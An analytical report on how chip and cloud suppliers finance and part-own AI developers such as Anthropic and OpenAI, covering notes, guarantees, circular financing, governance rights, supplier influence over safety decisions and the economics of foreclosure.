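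The 12% limit on Amazon's holding also prevents it from exchanging some of its convertible notes for shares yet, so it remains a lender for those notes. This gives it little protection. If Anthropic failed, Amazon could claim back the $5.2 billion it lent before shareholders received anything, but that is only 4% of the value of the shares due from these notes, which were worth about $129 billion at the flotation price.

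The notes also distort Anthropic's accounts, because they become a larger liability when its share price rises. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but $21.9 billion of that loss came from changes in the value of notes and similar contracts, which cost it no cash. The loss is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers.

Broadcom's deal ties the loan to the purchase most tightly, because Anthropic can spend the loan only on Broadcom's equipment. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic can cover these fees by giving Broadcom notes, up to a total of $42 billion, and the contract bars Broadcom from paying out any of the loan in cash.

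The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt each quarter. If a $1 billion note ran for five years at the lower rate, Anthropic would owe

$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion

At 13% it would owe $1.90 billion. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would hold unpaid notes and stop receiving rent, although it could try to lease the equipment to someone else.

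### Guarantees for data-centre debt

A supplier can also help a developer without providing money upfront, by guaranteeing part of what the developer owes to others. The supplier then pays only if the developer fails to.

Nvidia signed the largest known guarantee of this kind in August 2026. SB Energy, an arm of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. SoftBank is also an OpenAI shareholder and promised it $30 billion in the February funding round. Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. In exchange, that part of the site will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions, and Nvidia receives a stake in SB Energy.

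*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes what happens if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price. If it finds none, it must try to sell the site. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI must then repay Nvidia. If the guarantee covered $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion and have a claim on OpenAI for that amount. If Nvidia had to pay because OpenAI was insolvent, that claim would be worth little.

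Dina says the guarantee covers the value of the buildings, not the rent, but Nvidia's quarterly report is less clear-cut and limits it to "defined portions of lease and power payments". The report also shows that the full $105 billion is not yet at risk. Each part of the guarantee generally takes effect when OpenAI's lease on the corresponding phase begins. Nvidia expects the first of the nine phases in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

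NewStreet's estimate of $35 billion in chip sales per gigawatt gives a rough idea of why Nvidia accepted this. At that rate, 4.25 gigawatts would mean about $149 billion in sales. Nvidia keeps 75% of its revenue after production costs, or about $112 billion here. Its maximum payment under the guarantee is therefore close to its gross profit on one full set of chips for the site. The estimate dates from 2025 and concerned a different plan, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

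Nvidia also supports smaller customers. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of leases for specialist cloud providers and committed $36 billion to renting computing power from such companies. The providers buy Nvidia's hardware first, and Nvidia in effect promises to rent the capacity they can't rent to others, so its commitment shrinks as they find other customers.

Broadcom may have taken on a similar risk for Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor's page from June 2026, describes a plan to raise roughly $36 billion from lenders for a company that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover part of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected. At the time, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

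### A worked example of circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip designer with Nvidia's gross margin of 75% invests $10 billion in a developer. At that margin, chips that sell for $10 billion cost $2.5 billion to produce. The table compares three cases, in billions of dollars and before tax and other costs.

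| | Developer spends only the investment on chips | Developer adds $25 billion from others | No investment, chips go to another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash invested | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Chip revenue | +10 | +35 | +10 |
| Production cost | −2.5 | −8.75 | −2.5 |
| Net cash | −2.5 | +16.25 | +7.5 |
| Shares held, at cost | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends exactly that amount on chips that cost the supplier $2.5 billion to provide. The supplier's net outlay for its $10 billion of shares is then $2.5 billion. Its accounts look better than that, because they immediately show $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. If the developer later fails and the shares become worthless, the supplier records a $10 billion loss, perhaps years after the profit.

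The outcome changes when the developer brings in money from other investors, lenders or customers. At NewStreet's ratio of 35 to 10, the supplier is $16.25 billion ahead even if the shares become worthless after the developer has paid for its chips. The supplier recovers its investment once the additional sales reach

investment ÷ gross margin = 10 ÷ 0.75 = $13.3 billion

These must be sales the supplier would not otherwise have made. When chips are scarce, the supplier may have another buyer, as in the last column. Selling to that buyer would have earned it $7.5 billion without any risk on the developer. Compared with that sale, investing in a developer that spends only the supplier's money and then fails leaves the supplier $10 billion worse off.

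Most real cases have more steps. Much of OpenAI's spending on chips goes first to cloud companies, which keep part of it, and Nvidia owns shares in some of these companies. In September 2025, Nvidia held about 7% of CoreWeave, a stake worth $3 billion. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs for an estimated $7.5 billion, which returned Nvidia's money to it along with a large amount from other sources.

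Loans and guarantees increase the amount a supplier can lose if a customer fails. A supplier that only holds shares can lose no more than it paid for them, but one that has also given a guarantee may have to pay out more cash just as it loses a large customer and its shares in that customer plummet.

### Is the demand real?

Critics of these deals claim that suppliers create some of the demand they report. They also claim that a failure would spread further, because the same companies would lose money as sellers, shareholders and guarantors.

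In 2025 Kahn compared Nvidia's deals with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products. Just before the crash, Cisco and Nortel had each extended financing worth more than 10% of their annual revenue, and the five largest equipment makers together had lent more than 123% of their combined earnings. Many customers went bankrupt, and network equipment companies lost over 90% of their value in the following decade. However, Kahn added that such financing seemed to account for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue at the time of the comparison.

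Nvidia's exposure has grown since. The $58.1 billion it spent on AI companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026 equals about 20% of its revenue and 32% of its profit in that period. Adding the most it could owe under its guarantees brings the total to 91% of the profit. The comparison with the telecoms lenders is rough, because some of the money went to companies that buy no chips and the Ohio guarantee has not started. But it suggests that guarantees, more than share purchases, could bring Nvidia close to those lenders' position.

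By the same numbers, Nvidia's investments could have paid for at most a fifth of its sales in those months, even if every dollar had come straight back as an order. Some of the other sales may still depend on Nvidia, because lenders trust a borrower more when Nvidia backs it. Kahn quotes the analyst Jay Goldberg, who compares this to parents co-signing a mortgage.

Anthropic's finances are the best evidence that the demand is real. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of it in the first half of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so customers' payments covered its running costs, including computing, without new money from suppliers. Computing's share of revenue rose to about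 58% in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which it would hardly have done if it already had more computing power than it needed.

OpenAI's case is weaker. Nvidia wrote in August 2026 that AI developers and specialist clouds have significant demand for computing power but cannot yet get long-term financing on the terms available to companies with strong credit ratings. Nvidia uses this to justify its support, which includes a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI. The guarantee is compatible with real demand for OpenAI's products, but it also means OpenAI could not get the same terms alone.

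The second argument for the deals is cheaper capital. Start-ups have often paid interest of up to 15% to finance data centres, compared with 6% to 9% for a large established company. On $10 billion of debt, the difference between 15% and 8% is $700 million a year. However, the deals shift part of the risk of default from the lenders to Nvidia's shareholders. That makes sense only if Nvidia can judge the developer better than a bank can, or earns enough from the additional chip sales.

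Investors were doubtful when newspapers reported in July 2026 that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for the Ohio site and separately finance $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* reported that Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning and that the price of insurance against a default on its bonds rose sharply. The guarantee Nvidia signed a month later was for less than half of the reported $250 billion.

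Defenders also argue that the contracts secure supply. Anthropic announced agreements in May 2026 for up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Suppliers need firm orders before they build on this scale, and they make similar commitments to their own suppliers. Nvidia raised its purchase commitments for memory, manufacturing and other supplies from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. These commitments help companies plan while demand grows, but if a large developer failed, each company would still owe money to its own suppliers.

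The evidence so far weighs against the fear of inflated demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion by October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and Anthropic's customers are paying for much of its growth. The fear of shared losses is untested because no large developer has failed. That risk has become more serious since 2025, as suppliers have added guarantees and loans to their shareholdings.

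### Stakes compared with sales

When a supplier both owns part of a developer and sells to it, the size of its stake relative to its sales varies greatly along the supply chain. Suppliers rarely publish their yearly sales to a single developer, so the table uses Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, averaged over each contract's length. The table values Anthropic stakes at the flotation price of $83 a share and uses "at least" for companies that may own more than their placement shares.

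| Layer | Supplier and developer | Value of stake | Yearly sales to that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Mistral | €1.3 billion (price paid) | no direct sales |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, Anthropic | $0.5 billion | indirect, unpublished |
| Memory | Micron, Anthropic | at least $1 billion | indirect, unpublished |
| Chip design | Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion (price agreed) | mostly indirect, unpublished |
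| Chip design | Nvidia, Anthropic | at least $10 billion | unpublished |
| Chip design | AMD, Anthropic | $2.5 billion | unpublished |
| Chip design | Broadcom, Anthropic | $1 billion | unpublished |
| Cloud | Microsoft, Anthropic | at least $1 billion | unpublished; at least $44.9 billion over the contract |
| Cloud | Google, Anthropic | $147 billion | at least $17 billion |
| Cloud | Amazon, Anthropic | $161 billion | at least $11 billion |

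Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth more than the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon by 2036, and Google's stake is worth more than its $121.3 billion contract with Anthropic. Actual sales may exceed these minimums, but they are limited by Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending was $9.9 billion across all suppliers in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year, or a quarter of the value of Amazon's stake alone.

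Amazon and Google have more at stake as Anthropic's shareholders than as its suppliers. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Amazon would lose $16 billion, which is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to it for a year, even before subtracting Amazon's costs. Google would lose nearly $15 billion, which is less than a year's minimum payments to it but probably more than its profit on them.

Microsoft is mainly a seller to Anthropic, because its known Anthropic shares are worth a small fraction of the contract between them. It has far more to lose as a shareholder in OpenAI, where its stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025.

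Suppliers further up the chain have more at stake in their sales than in their shares of AI developers. TSMC owns 0.03% to 0.05% of Anthropic, depending on which shares one counts, and a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost it $50 million. A similar fall in OpenAI's value would cost Nvidia about $3 billion, while NewStreet estimates that one gigawatt of chips would bring Nvidia about $26 billion in gross profit. Nvidia does not name OpenAI as a customer, but it says in its quarterly report that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounts for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services.

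If a rival took over Anthropic's customers, Nvidia and TSMC could supply the rival and lose little. Amazon and Google could rent the same data centres to someone else, but their shares in Anthropic would still lose much of their value.

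## How much say does a supplier get over a developer it part-owns?

Amazon and Google have more money invested in Anthropic than any other supplier has, but their shares carry no vote. They may still have influence. A contract can let a supplier withhold money or block a deal, a developer may depend on the supplier for computing power and customers, and a supplier often learns things that ordinary shareholders don't.

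### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Anthropic has separated the right to its profits from the right to run it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five share classes, and Zinner reports who elects the company's seven directors.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits and value | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public and other investors | yes | one per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
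| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | same as Class A | none, unless the law requires one |
| F | a company of the seven co-founders | none | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | none | elects and removes four directors |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | none | certain limited matters only |

The general vote elects three directors, and the founders' company can fill all three seats alone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four. Anthropic set it up as an independent body of people with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. One of its five places was vacant at the time of the flotation. The trustees choose new trustees, so suppliers have no say in those appointments either.

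Giving the suppliers votes would change little. Amazon owns 14.6% of the shares. If every Class N share could vote like a Class A share, Amazon would have

14.6% × 49.9% = 7.3%

of the general vote, and no say over the trust's four seats. The founders and the trust would still control the board.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A supplier can therefore sell a vote that it could not use itself, which protects the resale value of its stake. Delaware law, under which Anthropic operates, makes a narrow exception to this voting restriction by generally giving a class of shareholders a vote on changes to the company's charter that would harm that class in particular.

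Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Rijo found two further arrangements that favour insiders. Employees lose their voting stock if they join a competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes two charities' shares under agreements the charities cannot revoke.

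So a supplier that wanted to change Anthropic's policy would have to persuade the founders or the trustees. They have legal grounds to refuse because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

Lichtenberg compares non-voting stakes like these with Microsoft's purchase of non-voting Apple shares in 1997, when Apple was in serious trouble. Apple also agreed to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. Microsoft got this important concession through a contract, without needing a vote.

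### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

Microsoft has never had a voting seat on OpenAI's board. Its influence came mostly from contracts, which the two companies rewrote in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

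| | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial claim | a share of profits up to a cap | about 27% of the company |
| Board | no vote; an observer from late 2023 to July 2024 | no vote; the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
| Cloud capacity | exclusive provider until January 2025, then first refusal on new capacity | no first refusal, but OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
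| Right to use OpenAI's models | only models from before AGI | models until 2032, including those from after AGI |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | an independent panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration |

Under the older terms, OpenAI's board could have kept the company's most powerful future models from Microsoft by declaring that they amounted to AGI. A board worried about how Microsoft would use such a model might have wanted that power, but the new agreement removed it. Microsoft gained a more secure claim on OpenAI's technology and gave up its control over where OpenAI obtained computing power.

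The right of first refusal had given Microsoft the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. Six days after the new agreement ended that right, OpenAI and Amazon announced a $38 billion cloud contract. They must have begun negotiating earlier, but OpenAI could now sign without first offering the business to Microsoft.

### When a contract works like a veto

News reports throughout 2025 said that OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and the two companies negotiated for months before OpenAI went ahead. That summer OpenAI also failed to complete its purchase of Windsurf, which makes AI tools for programmers. Bloomberg reported that one obstacle was Microsoft's right to OpenAI's technology, because Windsurf did not want to give Microsoft, a competitor, access to its own technology. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it affected the company's legal structure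 and, by this account, one of its largest planned acquisitions. Both were business decisions that did not involve the safety of a model.

The known contractual rights of Anthropic's suppliers are mostly about money. Zinner lists rights over when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries release payments and what happens if it does not pay rent. He adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

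Funding terms could affect safety decisions even if the supplier did nothing. Google can tie part of its funding to Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic postponed a model because of a failed safety test and then missed a revenue target, it might lose access to some of that funding, even if nobody at Google had objected to the delay. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is because Anthropic blacked out the targets.

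Google, AMD and Amazon had at most $27.5 billion of conditional funding left to provide, less than a quarter of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from its share sales in November. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic already had $131 billion before the flotation. It could therefore give up the conditional funding and still pay the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. The funding conditions would give the suppliers more power if Anthropic's revenue fell and other investors stopped offering money.

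### Dependence on computing power

Anthropic itself warns investors about this dependence. In its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, the company says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that the stakes create deep conflicts.

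The prospectus also warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft, for example, both own part of OpenAI. Google and Amazon also develop their own models, Gemini and Nova, which compete with Anthropic's Claude.

The warning isn't evidence that a cloud company has put Anthropic behind other customers. Companies list many possible harms in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) is somewhat better evidence. It reported in October that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from all three cloud companies, and that they increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor. Outlets in several countries made the same claim, but the reports trace back to one Wall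 Street Journal article about a leaked filing.

Customers have felt a shortage. In a note on the day of the flotation, the analyst Patience cited a November survey of companies that use AI. Among those using Claude, 62% said usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Google has its own chips and data centres, which may explain part of the gap. But the survey would look much the same if demand for Claude had simply grown faster than anyone could build data centres.

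A shortage of data-centre capacity gives a cloud company a quiet way to put pressure on Anthropic. The company can give the next finished data centre to another customer instead of cutting Anthropic off, and few people outside the two companies could tell whether the reason was technical, commercial or political.

### Do several suppliers make a developer independent?

A developer with several suppliers can refuse the demands of one and move some of its work to another. Anthropic has diversified its suppliers more than most developers and uses Amazon's Trainium accelerators, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (張, 2026), Anthropic describes itself as the only company to offer a frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms.

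OpenAI shows how a developer can end its dependence on a single supplier. It relied on Microsoft alone for cloud services until the terms loosened in January 2025. In October 2025 it agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators and ten gigawatts of chips it was designing with Broadcom. With Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon also supplying it, OpenAI no longer needs Microsoft's agreement to expand. In exchange, it made its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud.

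Aragon Research's *Can Anthropic Survive Without Google & AWS?* argues instead that Anthropic's promise to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud ended its neutrality and made it a core part of Amazon's and Google's businesses. That goes too far, since Anthropic has committed even more to Google and also buys from Microsoft, Broadcom and others. But the length of the contracts does limit how freely Anthropic can move work between suppliers. It owes minimum payments to Google until 2033 and to Amazon until 2036 and, as Sean noted, must make them whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic moved work away from Amazon in a dispute, it could have to pay both Amazon and the new supplier.

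Changing chips also takes a lot of work. Engineers tune a model's software to one type of accelerator and have to rewrite and retest parts of it for another. Anthropic has already done much of this work for three types, so it can switch more easily than a developer that has only used Nvidia's chips. Finding another supplier with enough spare chips is harder than adapting the software.

SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic and owns its competitor xAI, but it rents computing power to Anthropic under two agreements. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. That would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure with all suppliers in the third quarter of 2026.

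Either side can give 90 days' notice to end the SpaceX agreements, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May 2027. Anthropic can afford to rent the same amount elsewhere, but other suppliers may not have enough spare chips. SpaceX, a competitor that owns no shares in Anthropic, may therefore have more immediate power over it than any shareholder does.

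Many of the alternatives will arrive too late to help, and some may never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements as conditional or terminable, and Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. According to Patience, Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that no one has yet found.

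*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. This would make it less dependent on the cloud companies, but not on the companies that make the chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) points out that much of Anthropic's capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia. TSMC manufactures Trainium chips, TPUs and most of Nvidia's GPUs, so switching between the three does not remove TSMC's power over Anthropic, which does not depend on owning shares in it.

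Patience concludes that having several suppliers protects Anthropic, but that the large cloud companies, which own most of the capacity, keep considerable say over its costs. This seems right for costs, where the suppliers compete, but their interests may coincide on other questions. For instance, Amazon and Google both gain as shareholders when Anthropic grows faster, and Anthropic could not escape a shared preference for growth by moving work between them.

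### Sales channels

The cloud companies also bring Anthropic many of its customers. A business can buy access to Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through these marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the leaked filing, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $16.8 billion for the third quarter. On those figures, the marketplaces handled about $14.6 billion of sales in nine months.

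The cloud companies collect much of this money from customers and pass it on to Anthropic. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report based on Reuters' work, reports that customers owed Anthropic $909 million at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it, so a dispute with either could delay Anthropic's cash even if customers had paid on time.

The fees appear to have risen steeply. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, fees to the cloud marketplaces were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the marketplaces brought in 44% of revenue in that half too, they sold about $7.2 billion, and the fee was at least

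2.7 ÷ 7.2 = 0.375

or 37 cents on the dollar. The two figures may not count exactly the same payments, but such a large difference probably reflects a real increase.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* offers a likely reason. It cites a report that roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon has gone to Amazon. Under this formula, Amazon also receives half of what Anthropic gains by making Claude cheaper to run. For example, if the cost of running Claude for a customer fell from 68 cents per dollar of revenue to 26 cents, the gross profit would rise from 32 cents to 74, and Amazon's share would rise from 16 cents to 37.

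A cloud company could use the sales channel against Anthropic by promoting its own models or by offering Claude's new features late. According to 張, Anthropic was unhappy that engineers at Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling AI models, did not add its features quickly enough. Amazon's engineers could not customise Claude as deeply as they wanted. This looks more like an ordinary disagreement between business partners than an attempt to control Anthropic. If Amazon sold less of Claude, it would lose fees and probably reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic.

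Microsoft has less to lose. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that both companies want to rely less on other companies' AI. Microsoft wanted to use Claude less but still bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares the following month, so a supplier can evidently invest in a developer while planning to buy less from it.

More than half of Anthropic's revenue still comes from outside the marketplaces, so no cloud company can cut it off from all its customers. But many businesses prefer to buy software through a supplier they have already approved, and Anthropic could not quickly replace $14.6 billion of sales.

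### What the suppliers know

Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for a time, but the cloud companies can learn a good deal about Anthropic without one. They bill Anthropic for computing power, so they know how much it uses, and according to Anthropic's prospectus, their marketplaces give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

Anthropic warns that cloud companies may use what they learn to improve competing products. It is also concerned that knowledge of its prices and terms could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote Claude. A cloud company that can see both what customers pay for Claude and how much more capacity Anthropic needs can estimate what a month's delay in supplying it would cost Anthropic, which would help the cloud company in other negotiations.

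Microsoft's access to OpenAI goes further, because its licence covers the technology itself. If OpenAI decided to withhold a model from the public, Microsoft could still have the right to use it. The October 2025 agreement makes Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models subject to safety guardrails, but the public announcement did not specify who would decide whether the guardrails were good enough.

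### Has a supplier changed a safety decision?

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 comes closest to showing a supplier's influence over a developer it part-owns. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety left.

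Microsoft had no vote in this. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible, because they could continue the same work at a company that already had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. But the employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including the value of their shares, and another rich company could also have offered them jobs. Microsoft's position probably made the reversal faster and more likely, but it is impossible to tell whether the board would have held out otherwise. The decision was also about who ran OpenAI rather than about a particular model or safety rule.

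OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review important new models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Because Microsoft had access to the model, it could act before the joint review without having to change OpenAI's decision.

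Neither case shows a supplier using shares, or a threat to withhold chips, to make a developer drop a safety policy. No such case has become widely known. How much this counts as evidence depends on how likely it is that such pressure would become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it has happened, and that the public would learn of it in one case out of five. Having heard nothing, that person should lower the estimate only to

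(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44%

If the public would learn of it nine times out of ten, the estimate should fall to 9%.

The higher figure is more realistic for open conflicts. A shareholder vote at a listed company is public, and the 2023 crisis at OpenAI was in the news within hours. The lower figure is more realistic for private pressure, such as a phone call between executives or a late delivery with a plausible technical excuse. Developers may also avoid decisions they expect an important supplier to dislike, so the supplier never makes a demand that could leak. The record is short because most of the suppliers' money arrived in 2025 and 2026.

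There is some direct evidence that a developer can stay independent of a supplier that invests in it. Since Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic has continued to argue publicly for limits on chip sales to China, though Nvidia opposes such limits.

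## Do suppliers favour the developers they own shares in?

A supplier that owns part of a developer gains when that developer takes customers from its rivals. The supplier could help by refusing to sell the rivals chips or data-centre capacity, delivering late, or charging them more, which economists call foreclosure. But the supplier loses sales by doing this, so owning shares is not enough on its own to make foreclosure worthwhile.

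### When refusing a rival pays

Suppose a supplier owns a share a of developer A and also sells accelerators to A's rival, B. Each accelerator sells for $40,000, and the supplier keeps a margin m of $30,000 after production costs, which matches Nvidia's gross margin of 75%. A developer earns a profit p of $20,000 from each accelerator after paying for it. If the supplier refuses to sell one to B, a fraction d of the business B would have done with it moves to A, which buys more accelerators to serve the new customers. The rest disappears or runs on other companies' chips.

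The supplier loses its margin on the business that does not move to A, and gains its share of A's additional profit. Refusing pays only if

a·p·d > m·(1 − d)

which means that the stake must be larger than

a = m·(1 − d) ÷ (p·d)

| Business that moves from B to A | Supplier's lost margin | A's additional profit | Stake above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $10,000 | no stake is enough |
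| 70% | $9,000 | $14,000 | 64% |
| 80% | $6,000 | $16,000 | 38% |
| 90% | $3,000 | $18,000 | 17% |
| 95% | $1,500 | $19,000 | 8% |

Even a supplier that owned all of a developer would lose money by refusing to supply a rival if only half of the rival's business moved to that developer. Nvidia owns about 3.5% of OpenAI, so refusing to supply a rival would be profitable only if nearly 98% of the rival's business moved to OpenAI. That is implausible while customers can choose between several good models and the rival can use Google's or AMD's chips.

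The test may understate the supplier's incentive to refuse B. Some of B's customers may move to other developers that buy from the same supplier, and the supplier keeps its margin on them too. If 50% of the business moved to A and another 40% to such developers, the supplier would lose only $3,000, and a 30% stake in A would be enough to cover the loss. This is closer to Nvidia's position, because so many developers use its GPUs. But with a 3.5% stake, Nvidia would still lose by refusing B if much more than 1% of B's business left Nvidia's chips.

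### Who bears the loss

Economists usually analyse such cases with a framework from the legal scholar Steven Salop and the economist Daniel O'Brien, whose *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000) separates an owner's financial interest in a company from its control over the company. An owner that controls a competitor but holds only a small financial interest in it can do more harm than a full merger would, because it can sacrifice the competitor's profits and bear little of the loss.

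The direction of the investment matters for the same reason. *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) models two competing firms that buy from several suppliers. A firm that buys just enough of a supplier to control it can make the supplier refuse to sell to the other firm, and the supplier's remaining shareholders bear most of the loss. If the supplier buys into the firm instead, the supplier bears the whole loss from refusing the rival but has to share the gain with the firm's other shareholders. In their model, refusal is then unprofitable when the firm's shares are widely spread. It may still be profitable when the firm has a controlling shareholder with a very large stake, because fewer others share the gain.

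Most investments in AI developers run in this second, less dangerous direction, from supplier to customer. AMD's warrant is an exception because it gives OpenAI shares in its supplier. OpenAI could make AMD refuse other developers only if it controlled AMD. Without control, OpenAI has a reason to welcome AMD's sales to rival developers, because its shares let it profit from them.

The economists Hunold and Schluetter show that once a shareholder has influence, investments in either direction can have similar or even equivalent effects, because the part-owned company starts to take its shareholder's interests into account. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no voting rights, so the simple test, which assumes a passive shareholder, fits them fairly well.

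The size of a supplier's shareholding may understate its financial interest in favouring a developer. According to *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership*, a part-owner's incentive to foreclose (to cut off or disadvantage rivals) can be higher than, equal to or lower than under a full merger, depending on how easily it can extract the other company's profit by means other than its shares. A cloud company can do this through the fees it charges for selling a developer's models, but these fees encourage favouritism only if it earns more on one developer's models than on another's.

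Foreclosure does happen in other industries. Levy and colleagues cite five studies in which American cable companies that owned television networks tended to exclude other networks. Another study found that an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. But a study of American railways found that the Chicago Northwestern's share price rose when Union Pacific became more likely to gain control of it through a partial stake. Investors therefore probably did not expect Union Pacific to make it turn away business from competing railways.

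The cable companies and the refiner were integrated firms, which keep much more of the gain from favouritism than a 3% or 15% shareholder does. These studies are therefore better evidence about how a cloud company treats its own AI models than about how it treats a developer it part-owns.

### How a shortage changes the calculation

If demand exceeds supply, the supplier can refuse to sell an accelerator to B and sell it to A at the same price. It earns its $30,000 either way, but selling to A also brings it a·p, its share of A's profit, so a stake of any size can tip the choice.

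The table shows how large this advantage would be for some actual stakes, still assuming that each accelerator has a price of $40,000 and earns the developer a profit of $20,000. Cloud companies rent accelerators out instead of selling them, so for them the figures represent income over a chip's lifetime.

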